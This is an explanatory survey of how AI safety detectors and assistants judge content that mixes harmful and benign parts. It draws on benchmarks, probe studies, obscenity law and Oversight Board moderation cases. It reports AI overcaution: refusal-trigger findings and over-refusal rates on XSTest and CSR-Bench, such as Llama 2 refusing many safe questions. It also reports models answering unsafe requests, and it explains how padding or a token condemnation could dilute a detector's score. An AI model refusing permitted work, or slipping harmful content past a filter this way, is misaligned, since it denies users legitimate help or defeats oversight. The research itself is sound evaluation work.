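The results in the "only image unsafe" column also depend on how the benchmark labels these pairs. HoliSafe counts complying with any of these requests as a failure, while VLSU's annotators rated about 86% of pairs with an unsafe image and a safe text as borderline, which means a model should help. GPT-4o wrote HoliSafe's questions to become harmful in combination with the image, so its pairs may be more harmful than VLSU's. But part of a model's apparent weakness with unsafe images could come from HoliSafe's stricter standard.

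### Over-blocking and missed harm

A model could catch more combined harm just by refusing more often. Palaskar and colleagues tested this by telling two models either to be harmless or to be helpful, and measuring how often they refused:

| Model and instruction | Safe pairs refused | Borderline pairs refused | Unsafe pairs refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5, harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
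| Gemini 1.5, helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

With the helpful instruction, Gemini nearly stopped over-blocking borderline pairs, but it answered almost half of the unsafe ones. This looks like a lower threshold for answering, although the gap between its refusal rates for unsafe and borderline pairs also widened, from 28 to 44 points. Qwen did worse on both safe and unsafe pairs under the helpful instruction, refusing more of the safe ones and fewer of the unsafe ones.

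CSR-Bench measures both kinds of error on separate sets of questions. Of its 7,405 image-text pairs, 1,087 are harmful only in combination, and 296 have a text that looks harmful but an image that shows it isn't, such as a violent request about a video game. The rest test for social bias and for false claims about images. Liu and colleagues ran 16 models and scored their responses with GPT-5 Nano. Here are four of the models:

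| Model | Combined harm handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between the safety and helpfulness scores. Qwen3-VL shows this trade-off, since its standard version is safer and its reasoning version is more helpful. Across all 16 models, however, the correlation is only about −0.3, and leaving out the two standard Qwen3-VL models changes it to about +0.3. Gemini 3 Pro was second best at handling combined harm and best at answering harmless requests, so a model can do well on both.

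The text-only controls support this. Liu and colleagues had a Gemini model rewrite each image and question as a single sentence with the same meaning, and gave these sentences to 13 of the models. When given the original image and question instead, 12 of the 13 responded less safely to harmful combinations, and all 13 wrongly refused more harmless requests. A stricter or looser threshold would improve one score and worsen the other, so the 12 models that did worse on both were less able to tell harmful combinations from harmless ones when given the image.

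The rewritten sentence makes the task easier because the model doesn't have to interpret an image or combine the parts itself. Even so, no model handled more than 71% of the harmful requests safely in this form. Some failures must therefore occur because models don't recognise the danger in a situation that the text describes explicitly.

### Recognising a hazard without judging it unsafe

A model might miss a harmful combination because it can't detect the hazard in the image, or because it fails to connect the hazard with the request. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations using 60 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same request, but a small edit to one makes the combination unsafe, for example by putting a detergent pod on a child's saucer.

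The researchers asked three models whether each combination was safe. They also asked a direct question about the edit, such as whether the item on the saucer was a detergent pod:

| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question answered correctly for both images | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Safety verdict correct for both images | 28 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
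| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard recognised | 19 | 30 | 12 |

In total, the models recognised the hazard in 61 of the 78 unsafe images that they judged safe. InternVL3 got 15 pairs right, no more than random answers would on average, since both verdicts in a pair have to be right. But in all three models, a randomly chosen safe combination had roughly an 80% chance of being scored as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so the scores weren't random, and a badly placed threshold explains some of the errors.

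"Recognised" here means the model could answer a question that named the hazard. A person who overlooks a detergent pod while clearing the table might still spot it when asked about it, so these results don't show that the models noticed the hazard when judging safety.

Controls with 57 further pairs show how much the verdict depends on both the image and the request. In each pair, the image stays the same and one word of the request changes, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. The three models judged 43, 39 and 28 pairs correctly with the image and 23, 16 and 10 without it, so the wording alone was sometimes enough. A written caption worked almost as well as the image, with 42, 38 and 24 correct pairs.

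Gemma-3 also classified 23 of the 60 images from the unsafe pairs as unsafe when they were shown without a request, although two annotators had agreed that each image was harmless alone. Some of its correct verdicts on the pairs may therefore be based on the image alone, so an interaction test has to include each part by itself as well as the harmful pair.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used activation patching to trace where the information goes. They copied hidden states from a model's run on a safe input into its run on the matching unsafe one, and measured how far the verdict moved back towards "safe". For the image pairs, copying the hidden states for the edited region worked in early layers, those for the text after the image in middle layers, and those for the final token from a point about 54% to 69% of the way through the network onwards. So the verdict seems to depend on information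 passing from the image to the text and then to the final token.

For hazards that the models recognised but judged safe, the hidden states in the edited region changed about as much as they did in correctly judged pairs. The hidden states of the text after the image changed only 9% to 20% as much. When the question was about the edit itself, the hidden states of that text changed 75% to 85% as much. As with the diluted cyberattack requests to Gemini, the hidden states contained the information, but it didn't affect the verdict.

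The researchers then strengthened the attention from the text to the parts of the image that pushed it most towards "unsafe". On pairs they hadn't used to choose the settings, this raised the three models' combined total of correct pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180, and recovered 32 of the 59 hazards that the models had recognised but missed. None of the alternatives, which included shifting the threshold and strengthening attention to the whole image, recovered more than 18. This is good evidence that weak transfer from image to text causes many of the misses, though it doesn't cause all of them. On 600 less tightly matched pairs from another benchmark, every model still misjudged more than half after the change.

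Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in written answers. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harmful content was in the words, but to 53.3% when the hazard was in the image. In 37% of the 200 unsafe answers they inspected, the model gave no sign of noticing the hazard. In the other 63%, it responded to the hazard without treating it as dangerous, for example by identifying a firearm and then giving tips on swapping its parts.

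Models also miss harmful aims that are spread over fragments of a long text, even when they can piece the aim together, as Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*

### Quotation and counter-speech

The bus post is an example of counter-speech, which responds to hate by condemning or contradicting it. Counter-speech often quotes the words it objects to, so a detector that reacts to particular words will flag it.

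*HateCheck* (2020) tests detectors for this weakness. Each of its functional tests checks one ability using hateful and harmless examples. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), which used the same approach, illustrates it with "I hate women", which a detector should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it shouldn't. Some of HateCheck's tests use hateful-looking words in a harmless context, such as counter-speech, negated hate (for example, a statement that nobody should hate women) and slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed.

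The researchers tested detectors based on language models as well as two commercial products. The detectors performed poorly on counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs, and the researchers concluded that they were too sensitive to certain keywords and phrases. A detector that uses its highest token score as the score for the whole text has the same weakness if it scores the slur highly, because condemnation elsewhere in the text can help only by lowering the slur's own score.

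Newer models seem much better at this kind of reading. One group of questions in CSR-Bench covers negation, idioms, professional jargon and requests for explanation, and the 16 models answered between 87% and 99% of these harmless requests. They did worse on harmless requests about fiction and games (55% to 93%), and on requests that only resembled something their policies forbid (30% to 87%). But these are general assistants answering questions with images, so the results don't measure how often a moderation detector flags someone who quotes a slur to condemn it.

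Testing that properly requires a control for dilution. If a detector's score falls when a condemning sentence surrounds a slur, it may have understood the sentence, or it may have reacted to the extra harmless words. Comparing additions of equal length would separate these effects. Suppose a detector gives these scores:

| Added to a post that contains only the slur | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.90 |
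| 30 words about the weather | 0.60 |
| 30 words agreeing with the slur | 0.85 |
| 30 words condemning it | 0.30 |

Adding the condemnation lowers the score by 0.60, but adding talk about the weather lowers it by 0.30, so only half of the drop is due to the condemnation itself. A detector that gave all three longer versions a score of 0.60 would appear to recognize counter-speech if the experimenter tested only the last one.

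How much context should lower a harm rating also depends on the type of harm. Condemning a slur changes what the speaker is doing with it, and courts and platforms often take that into account. A detector that is monotone under addition can't, because added text never lowers its harm rating. But condemning the gas instructions in the flat guide leaves them as usable as before. If a detector excused harmful content whenever a disapproving sentence came with it, someone could publish the instructions by adding a sentence that condemns them.

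## How courts and platforms judge mixed material

Detectors are trained and tested on labelled examples, and annotators need a rule for labelling mixed ones. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if it contained a harmful passage, however much Wikipedia text surrounded it. VLSU's annotators usually rated an unsafe image as only borderline when it was paired with a harmless question. A detector that learned either kind of label perfectly would make many mistakes when tested on the other.

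Courts have argued about such rules for more than 150 years, mostly in obscenity cases. Obscenity is a very different harm from instructions for making poisonous gas, but judges also had to decide whether a bad passage was enough to condemn a whole work or could be excused by the rest of it.

### From marked passages to whole works

The English case *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868) concerned *The Confessional Unmasked*, a 76-page pamphlet of extracts from Catholic theology manuals. A small Protestant group sold it as an attack on the Catholic Church. Mullin (2018), in *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked*, describes a dry first half about doctrine and a second half of increasingly explicit questions about sex. According to the Attorney General's account in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a lower judge had found that half of the pamphlet was obscene, but that the seller aimed to expose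 the practice of confession and not to make money.

The higher court held that selling the book was an offence even if the seller's purpose was good. Under what became the Hicklin test, a publication was obscene if "the matter charged as obscenity" tended to deprave and corrupt people who were open to such influences and might come across it. Mullin suspects that the group's purpose wasn't very good anyway, and that it was making steady money from a sex book with theology as the excuse.

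In *United States v. Bennett* (1879), the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York reviewed the conviction of a man who had sent a pamphlet about marriage, *Cupid's Yokes*, through the post. The prosecutor had marked certain passages, and the trial judge told the jury to judge the case on those alone. The defence wanted the jury to consider the whole essay, but the trial judge refused because anyone could then post filthy stories by attaching them as notes to an essay on honesty. Three judges unanimously let the conviction stand. Because half of the pamphlet was obscene, they didn't have to decide what to do about a single bad passage. But the words "matter charged as obscenity" left room for prosecutors to choose the passages.

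Under the rule in *Bennett*, an 1879 obscenity case, diluting an obscene book with harmless pages could not help the defendant. But the trial judge said the book had to be obscene in a "substantial part", so a stray word might not have been enough.

Like max pooling, the Hicklin test has a high rate of false positives. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the test because judging isolated passages by their effect on the most susceptible readers could catch serious writing about sex. Jurors would instead decide whether, to the average person, the dominant theme of the material, "taken as a whole", appealed to prurient interest, meaning a lustful interest in sex. Replacing the most susceptible reader with an average one is rather like raising a detector's threshold. The Court still upheld Roth's conviction, so judging the whole work does not guarantee an acquittal.

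### How much good material redeems a bad work

*Roth* left open how much worthwhile content a work needs to be protected. In *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), three justices answered that a state could ban a book only if it was "utterly without redeeming social value." Read literally, this is the reverse of the any-harm rule, because a little value anywhere could save the whole book.

In *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out the easiest way to exploit such a rule, remarking that a quotation from Voltaire on a book's flyleaf would not redeem an otherwise obscene publication. The case concerned the publisher of an underground newspaper, who had received two consecutive one-year sentences and $2,000 in fines.

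One count concerned an article about the arrest of the newspaper's photographer for possessing obscene material. The article ran with two small pictures of a nude couple embracing, which it described as similar to those seized from the photographer. The justices reversed the conviction because the pictures were relevant to the article and the article was not just an excuse to print them. They didn't decide whether the state could have banned the pictures if they had been published alone.

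The other count concerned "Sex Poem", one of eleven poems on a two-page spread. The justices treated its placement among other poems as one sign of an attempt at serious art, though they conceded that many readers would think the attempt had failed. They reversed that conviction too.

In *Kois*, the article helped the publisher because it was connected with the pictures, not because of how much harmless material it added. An unrelated quotation from Voltaire would not have helped. The earlier comparison between thirty words about the weather and thirty words condemning a slur tests whether a detector makes the same distinction. By this standard, the random Wikipedia filler in *LongGuard* shouldn't affect the verdict, even at more than 30,000 words, because it is unrelated to the harmful material.

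The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) replaced the *Memoirs* test with three conditions, all of which a work must meet to be obscene:

- the work, taken as a whole, appeals to prurient interest by the standards of the community;
- it shows or describes sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way;
- the work, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

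The condition about explicit conduct doesn't include the words "taken as a whole", so a single scene could meet it. Adding harmless material doesn't remove that scene, but it can change the verdict by giving the whole work serious value. The Court's example was medical books, which need graphic illustrations of the body. A token addition is not enough, because the work as a whole must have serious value. Juries and appeal courts decide whether it does.

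### Cases where a part is enough

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which concerned sexual images of real children, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the material "need not be considered as a whole". The Court was mainly concerned with the harm to the children used to make the images, which a thoughtful essay printed around such an image does not undo.

Twenty years later, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that could also punish people for owning acclaimed films made without any child actors. The Court returned to judging the work as a whole, objecting that one explicit scene doesn't settle a film's artistic merit. Together, the two cases suggest that it is sensible to judge a part alone when its harm doesn't depend on what surrounds it. The gas instructions in the flat guide meet that condition, as the material in *Ferber* did.

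In Britain, by contrast, the *Obscene Publications Act, 1959* treats an article made up of two or more distinct items as obscene if any one item, taken as a whole, tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers. The Act therefore judges each item as a whole but applies the any-harm rule across items. This resembles chunked detection, except that the divisions follow the content instead of falling every 256 words. A magazine with one obscene story is obscene even if its other nineteen articles are about gardening, but surrounding an explicit page with a longer and better story might keep that story from being judged obscene. The Act also has a separate defence for publication in the public good.

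The outcome then depends on what counts as an item. The flat guide looks like one item with twenty paragraphs. If twenty tenants had each contributed a tip under their own name, it would look more like twenty items. Items are harder to count online, where a conversation could be a single item or hundreds of short ones. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Obscene Publications*, cites a 2012 appeal in which judges applied the Act to an explicit internet conversation, and notes that publication to one other person is enough.

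At least one American law directly uses the share of a website's material that is harmful. Texas requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual material harmful to minors, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in 2025. If a court measured the share by counting pages, a site with 400 harmful pages out of 1,000 could escape the requirement by adding 200 harmless ones.

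Here is how harmless additions affect the verdict under each rule:

| Rule | What decides the verdict | Effect of adding harmless material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hicklin test, as in *Bennett* | The passages the prosecutor marked | None |
| *Roth* | The dominant theme of the whole work | Helps if it changes the dominant theme |
| *Memoirs* | Whether the work has any social value | A small amount could be enough |
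| *Miller* | Explicit conduct, plus the appeal and value of the whole work | Helps if it gives the whole work serious value |
| *Ferber* | The image | None |
| 1959 Act | The worst distinct item | Helps only within that item |
| Texas age-verification law | The harmful share of the website | Helps by lowering the share |

### Bans with exceptions

Large platforms mostly ban kinds of content but list contexts where they allow it. Facebook's hate speech policy in 2021, for example, let users share someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, and use hostile terms about themselves or in an empowering way. Its nudity policy allowed uncovered female nipples for educational or medical purposes. YouTube has long made exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic videos, and Facebook has left up some posts that break its rules because they were newsworthy.

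Under such a policy, one part of a post can trigger the ban and the rest can lift it. This resembles *Miller*, except in how unclear cases are decided. In an obscenity trial, the prosecutor has to prove that the work lacks serious value, so an ambiguous book should stay on sale. Facebook required users to "clearly indicate their intent" and, in internal guidance, told moderators to lean towards removal when the intent was unclear, so an ambiguous mixed post would tend to come down.

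The Oversight Board reviews moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which owns both platforms. Several of its cases depended on how to judge posts that mixed harmful and benign material.

### A picture made of eight photographs

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram with a Portuguese title about the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions. Five showed uncovered nipples, and in the other three the nipple was covered by a hand or out of shot. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to find nudity in photos removed the whole post without human involvement. This also took down the three photographs that broke no rule.

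Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had chosen the case, and called the removal a mistake. By then the October awareness campaign the user had joined was over. The Board still ruled on the case. It overturned the original removal because the nudity policy expressly allowed nipples to be shown to raise breast cancer awareness. It also noted that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" at the top left of the picture.

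The correct verdict depended on the title, a few words that took up a small part of the image, so no way of pooling scores for the eight photographs would have helped much. If the five showing nipples scored 0.95 for nudity and the other three 0.05, the maximum would be 0.95 and the mean 0.61, and both would flag the post at a threshold of 0.5. The number of photographs showing nipples didn't matter to the rule either, since all eight could have shown them under this title, while even one would have broken the rule under a title about something else.

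The Board recommended better detection of text laid over images, appeals to a human reviewer, and regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals. It accepted that some content, such as intimate images shared without consent, may need automatic removal because delay does irreparable harm.

### A hateful phrase as the title of an artwork

In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells that records stories. The artist had made it after the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quotes a phrase that summed up the policy behind such schools. In the rest of the post, the artist explained the images on the belt, apologised for any pain to survivors, and said the purpose was to raise awareness.

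According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt*, one classifier was not very confident that the post broke the hate speech policy. A second classifier predicted that many people might see it, so the system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it. The artist appealed, and another reviewer, who didn't know that anyone had contested an earlier decision, also judged it to be hate speech. Meta couldn't explain why two people had made the same mistake, since its moderators don't record their reasons.

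The Board overturned the removal. It accepted that "Kill the Indian" could be hate speech in isolation, but found that the post as a whole condemned the hatred it quoted. The artist had put the title in quotation marks and told the story from the victims' side, and the comments showed that readers had understood. The Board didn't think an explicit statement of purpose was necessary, although this post had one. Meta warned moderators in its guidance that a clear statement of intent would not always change the meaning of hate speech. That is a reasonable precaution, because otherwise anyone could excuse a slur by adding such a statement.

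The case also exposed a problem with Meta's labels. Reviewers marked posts only as violating or non-violating, without recording whether an acceptable post had needed an exception. The wampum belt post, correctly judged, would get the same label as an ordinary photo. Meta told the Board that it would have to collect examples of permitted counter-speech by hand before it could measure how accurately it judged them. It couldn't see the problem in its overall accuracy figures, because such posts are a small part of everything it reviews. A detector trained on these labels would also have to infer the exception from examples in which the same phrase is sometimes acceptable and sometimes not.

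### Context that did not help, and context that made things worse

A harmless setting doesn't always exempt harmful content from removal. In the Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021), a user in the Netherlands shared a video of a young child meeting three adults in costume. One played Sinterklaas, the Dutch St Nicholas, and two played his helper Zwarte Piet, with blackened faces and Afro wigs. Facebook removed the video, and the Board upheld the removal because the hate speech policy expressly banned caricatures of Black people in blackface. The child and the holiday were also part of the context, but they didn't turn the caricature into criticism of blackface.

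The rest of a post can also make one part of it harmful. In 2022 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a cartoon it had left up, which depicted ethnic Serbs in the Croatian town of Knin as rats. The post didn't name Serbs, so a reviewer checking each part for an attack on a named group would have found none. The Board asked Meta to tell reviewers that even implicit references to a protected group break its hate speech rule if people would reasonably understand them.

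### Sentence, post, thread or account

In all these cases, someone first had to choose how much of the material to judge together. The choice is easy for a novel, but Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out in a separate opinion in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002) that the "whole" on the Web could be an image, a page, an entire site or a group of linked sites. The wampum belt's title was hateful on its own but acceptable as part of the post, so a moderator applying the same policy sentence by sentence would have reached a different verdict from the Board's.

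The effect of a larger unit depends on the rule. Suppose that one post in 1,000 breaks a platform's rules, and that these posts are scattered at random. Here is the share of units that would count as harmful:

| Unit | Harmful if any post is | Harmful if most posts are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One post | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Thread of 40 posts | 3.9% | Almost none |
| Account with 500 posts | 39% | Almost none |

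In reality a few accounts are responsible for much of the harm, so 39% is too high. But a larger unit still makes more of the platform look harmful under the any-harm rule and nearly all of it look clean under a majority rule. Two studies of the same posts could report very different amounts of harm just because one counted posts and the other counted accounts.

Neither rule is a good basis for closing accounts, so platforms often count violations over a period. YouTube, for example, has long closed channels that receive three strikes within 90 days. A channel can't cancel a strike by uploading harmless videos. The drawback is that prolific channels reach the limit sooner, even if the same share of their videos is harmful. If one video in 500 earns a strike, a channel that uploads 1,000 videos in 90 days has about a one in three chance of getting at least three strikes, while a channel that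 uploads ten has about a one in a million chance.

Courts and platforms can also consider more material than they rule on. In *Kois*, the justices ruled on one poem but considered the poems around it. In the wampum case, the Oversight Board ruled on one post but used the comments below it as evidence of what the post meant. The nudity classifier in the breast cancer case had too little evidence because it missed the title of the picture it was judging. A detector can, like the Board, assess a single post with the whole thread as context. But the thread then becomes part of its input, and a long, harmless thread could lower the harm score of a post that should be removed.

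## Test pairs that differ in one part

An experimenter can test whether a detector reacts to the harmful part of an input by changing only that part. For example, replacing the gas instructions in the flat guide with a paragraph about storing cleaning products safely changes the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". A detector that gives both versions the same verdict is wrong about one of them, even if it does well on ordinary test sets.

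A group of inputs like this is called a contrast set. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed adding contrast sets to language benchmarks of all kinds. A benchmark's creators make small edits to some of its examples, usually to change the correct answer. Most of the wording stays the same, so a model that relies on incidental wording will tend to get the edited version wrong.

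Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had already used such edits for training. They paid people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, with no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of original reviews and 92.0% of edited ones correctly. In the combined data, a film's genre no longer predicted the reviewer's opinion. But in tests on sexism and hate speech, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that models trained with edited data had higher false-positive rates than models trained without it.

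### Counting a pair only if both verdicts are right

The consistency score is the fraction of contrast sets in which a detector judges every member correctly, which for a pair means both inputs.

Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests about household chemicals and 100 harmless ones about cooking. A detector that flags any mention of a dangerous chemical might flag 98 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 98%. Suppose the test instead pairs each harmful request with a harmless twin that mentions the same chemical but asks how to store it. If the detector flags 95 of the twins, its accuracy drops to 51.5% and its consistency can't be higher than 5%.

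If accuracy on the pairs is a, consistency is at most a and at least 2a − 1. Coin flips get 50% of verdicts right and have a consistency of 25%. A detector that always gives both members of a pair the same verdict also gets 50% right, but its consistency is zero.

Gardner and colleagues report that a model that sorted film reviews was right on 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones, and got both versions right 77.8% of the time. People did about equally well on both (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews weren't simply harder. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

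*HaloGuard 2.0* tested its detector on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The first version classified only 13.9% of pairs correctly, well below what coin flips would score. In its training data, 98% of unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the detector could do well on that data using only the prompt.

A high consistency score can be misleading too. In an early attempt at a fix, the researchers trained the detector on pairs whose safe and unsafe replies came from different language models. Its consistency rose to 88%, but its average F1 on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They suspect the detector had partly learned to tell the models' writing styles apart.

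Consistency also depends on the threshold. If the harmless member of a pair scores 0.6 and the harmful one 0.9, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags both and fails the pair, even though it ranks them correctly. Reporting how often the harmful member scores higher is therefore also useful.

### Detectors that learned the wording around the harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. They trained each probe to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and each was more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the harmful requests while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread.

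All the rewritten requests were harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them correctly, depending on the model and the datasets. The probes had learned to associate the requests' benign frame, such as "how to make a", with harm because it was more common in the harmful training examples than in the ordinary instructions. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to remove this frame, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

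That recovery doesn't mean the probes classify paraphrased requests well. Probes trained on one set of harmful requests missed more than half of the requests in two other sets, so they may label almost any request with unfamiliar wording as harmless.

The original datasets were also easy to sort without understanding harm. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases got between 84% and 100% right. Wang and colleagues argue that the language models understand harm, because the models classified at least 96% of examples correctly when asked directly. But this test used the original datasets, not the rewritten requests, so it is weak evidence.

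Better training data may solve much of the problem. Probes can often predict the labels in a public safety dataset from the words alone, so Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets entirely from pairs. One pair matches a request about which printer makes convincing twenty-pound notes with a request about stage money. If a word kept appearing on only one side of the pairs, they used it on the other side in later pairs. A separate dataset presents the same content with two policy clauses, only one of which it violates, so a probe can't predict the label from the content alone.

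Probes trained on up to a million labels did learn these distinctions, and they performed better on larger models. On pairs of true and false statements, the chance that a random false statement scored below a random true one was 18% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 5.6% for one with 72 billion. This measure compares statements across pairs and doesn't use a threshold, so it isn't a consistency score. But the results are evidence that probes can learn more than superficial patterns.

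### Harmless details that cause refusals

Assistants can learn a similar mistake from safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. An assistant trained to refuse it may also learn to refuse other requests that contain "create a video" or "can you help me". The paper calls these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

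To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71% after training on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The trained model refused 45% of looser rewrites, which could leave out details such as the cabinet. The refusals therefore depended partly on resemblance to the training requests, but the model had also become much more cautious in general.

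The remedy is to train the assistant to answer harmless requests that contain the triggers. The researchers compared 248 such requests with about 22,000 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. Here are the averages over five harmless and three harmful benchmarks:

| Safety training of Llama 3 | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% | 83.4% |
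| With about 22,000 general instructions | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| With 248 matched requests | 28.5% | 4.4% |

The model trained with general instructions refused 96% of school maths problems, compared with 1% for the model trained with matched requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original model's level, but the refusal rates they report are higher than the original model's on all five harmless benchmarks. They identified refusals by keywords, so a reply that apologised and then helped could count as a refusal.

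Training only on harmless examples near the boundary can instead make a detector miss harmful content. *HaloGuard 2.0* relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe examples. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the detector had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that look unsafe, in ten groups that include figures of speech, video games and historical events. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The test also contains 200 unsafe questions, made by minimal edits to the safe ones, such as changing the process to a person. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

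In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Mistral's model fully or partly refused fewer than 2%, but it also answered some of the most unsafe questions.

More recent detectors vary widely in how many of the safe questions they flag. The detector in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flagged 4.8%, while the probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80%. The questions are only partly different in kind from the 2026 detector's training data, although its paper calls the test out-of-domain. The training data came from WildGuard, and Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, based some of it on XSTest's ten groups.

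GPT-4 wrote WildGuard's contrastive prompts, some of which only look unsafe while others discuss sensitive topics harmlessly. The training data has about 6,000 of these prompts and about 16,500 direct harmful prompts from the same process, so most of the harmful prompts can't have a harmless partner of their own.

Rao and colleagues tested whether this material helped by removing all the direct synthetic prompts, both harmful and harmless. Average F1 for harmful prompts fell from 86.1 to 83.6 on public benchmarks but rose from 88.9 to 89.8 on WildGuard's own test. Because they removed both kinds of prompt together, the comparison can't show how much the contrastive prompts helped.

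*HaloGuard 1.0* pairs harmful prompts with 155,769 harmless ones that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) adds a third version, a dual-use request that could have a harmful or a harmless purpose. Four people checked its sets and agreed with the intended purpose at least 98% of the time.

### The same words with a different image

For inputs that combine an image and a text, an experimenter can change one and keep the other. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made 10,115 pairs with identical text but different images and opposite labels. They edited some unsafe images to be safe and some safe images to be unsafe. If they had edited in only one direction, a model could have learned to spot traces of editing instead of the hazard.

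A language model rated the safety of these requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning safer. The text alone averaged 3.84, the text with the safe image 4.26, and the text with the unsafe image 2.51. In two older datasets, adding the image changed the average by only about 0.2, though changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

The pairs are for training a model to prefer a reply when it comes with the matching image rather than the other image in the pair. Training on the full dataset raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe replies across eight benchmarks from 71.5% to 96.9%.

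Most of that gain didn't require this method. All the models in the comparison were first trained on preferred replies from ContraSafe-VL, and further training on the best rival dataset reached 95.5%. Removing the pairs worsened the balance between unsafe replies and needless refusals, which is better evidence that they help. One of the three models that voted on the pairs' labels also judged the safety of the replies, so the results may partly reflect that model's preferences. Wu and colleagues measured unsafe replies and needless refusals on separate questions, so their results don't give a consistency score.

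In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) scored models on pairs that shared an image but had different words printed on it. No model judged both versions correctly in more than 35% of the 457 pairs, although the best open model reached a macro-F1 of 76 on the full benchmark. In almost every setting, models gave both versions the same verdict in more than half of the pairs.

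### A contrast set for mixed inputs

A contrast set for mixed inputs also needs edits that should leave the verdict unchanged. The table shows how three simple detectors judge six versions of the flat guide. The word detector flags any text that names the cleaning products. The share detector flags a text if more than 4% of its paragraphs are harmful. The short-window detector judges paragraphs perfectly but reads only the first twelve.

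| Version of the guide | Correct verdict | Word detector | Share detector | Short-window detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with the gas instructions in paragraph 11 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Gas instructions removed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gas instructions replaced by advice on storing the same products | Pass | Flag (wrong) | Pass | Pass |
| Gas instructions moved to the end | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass (wrong) |
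| Original plus twenty unrelated paragraphs at the end | Flag | Flag | Pass (wrong) | Flag |
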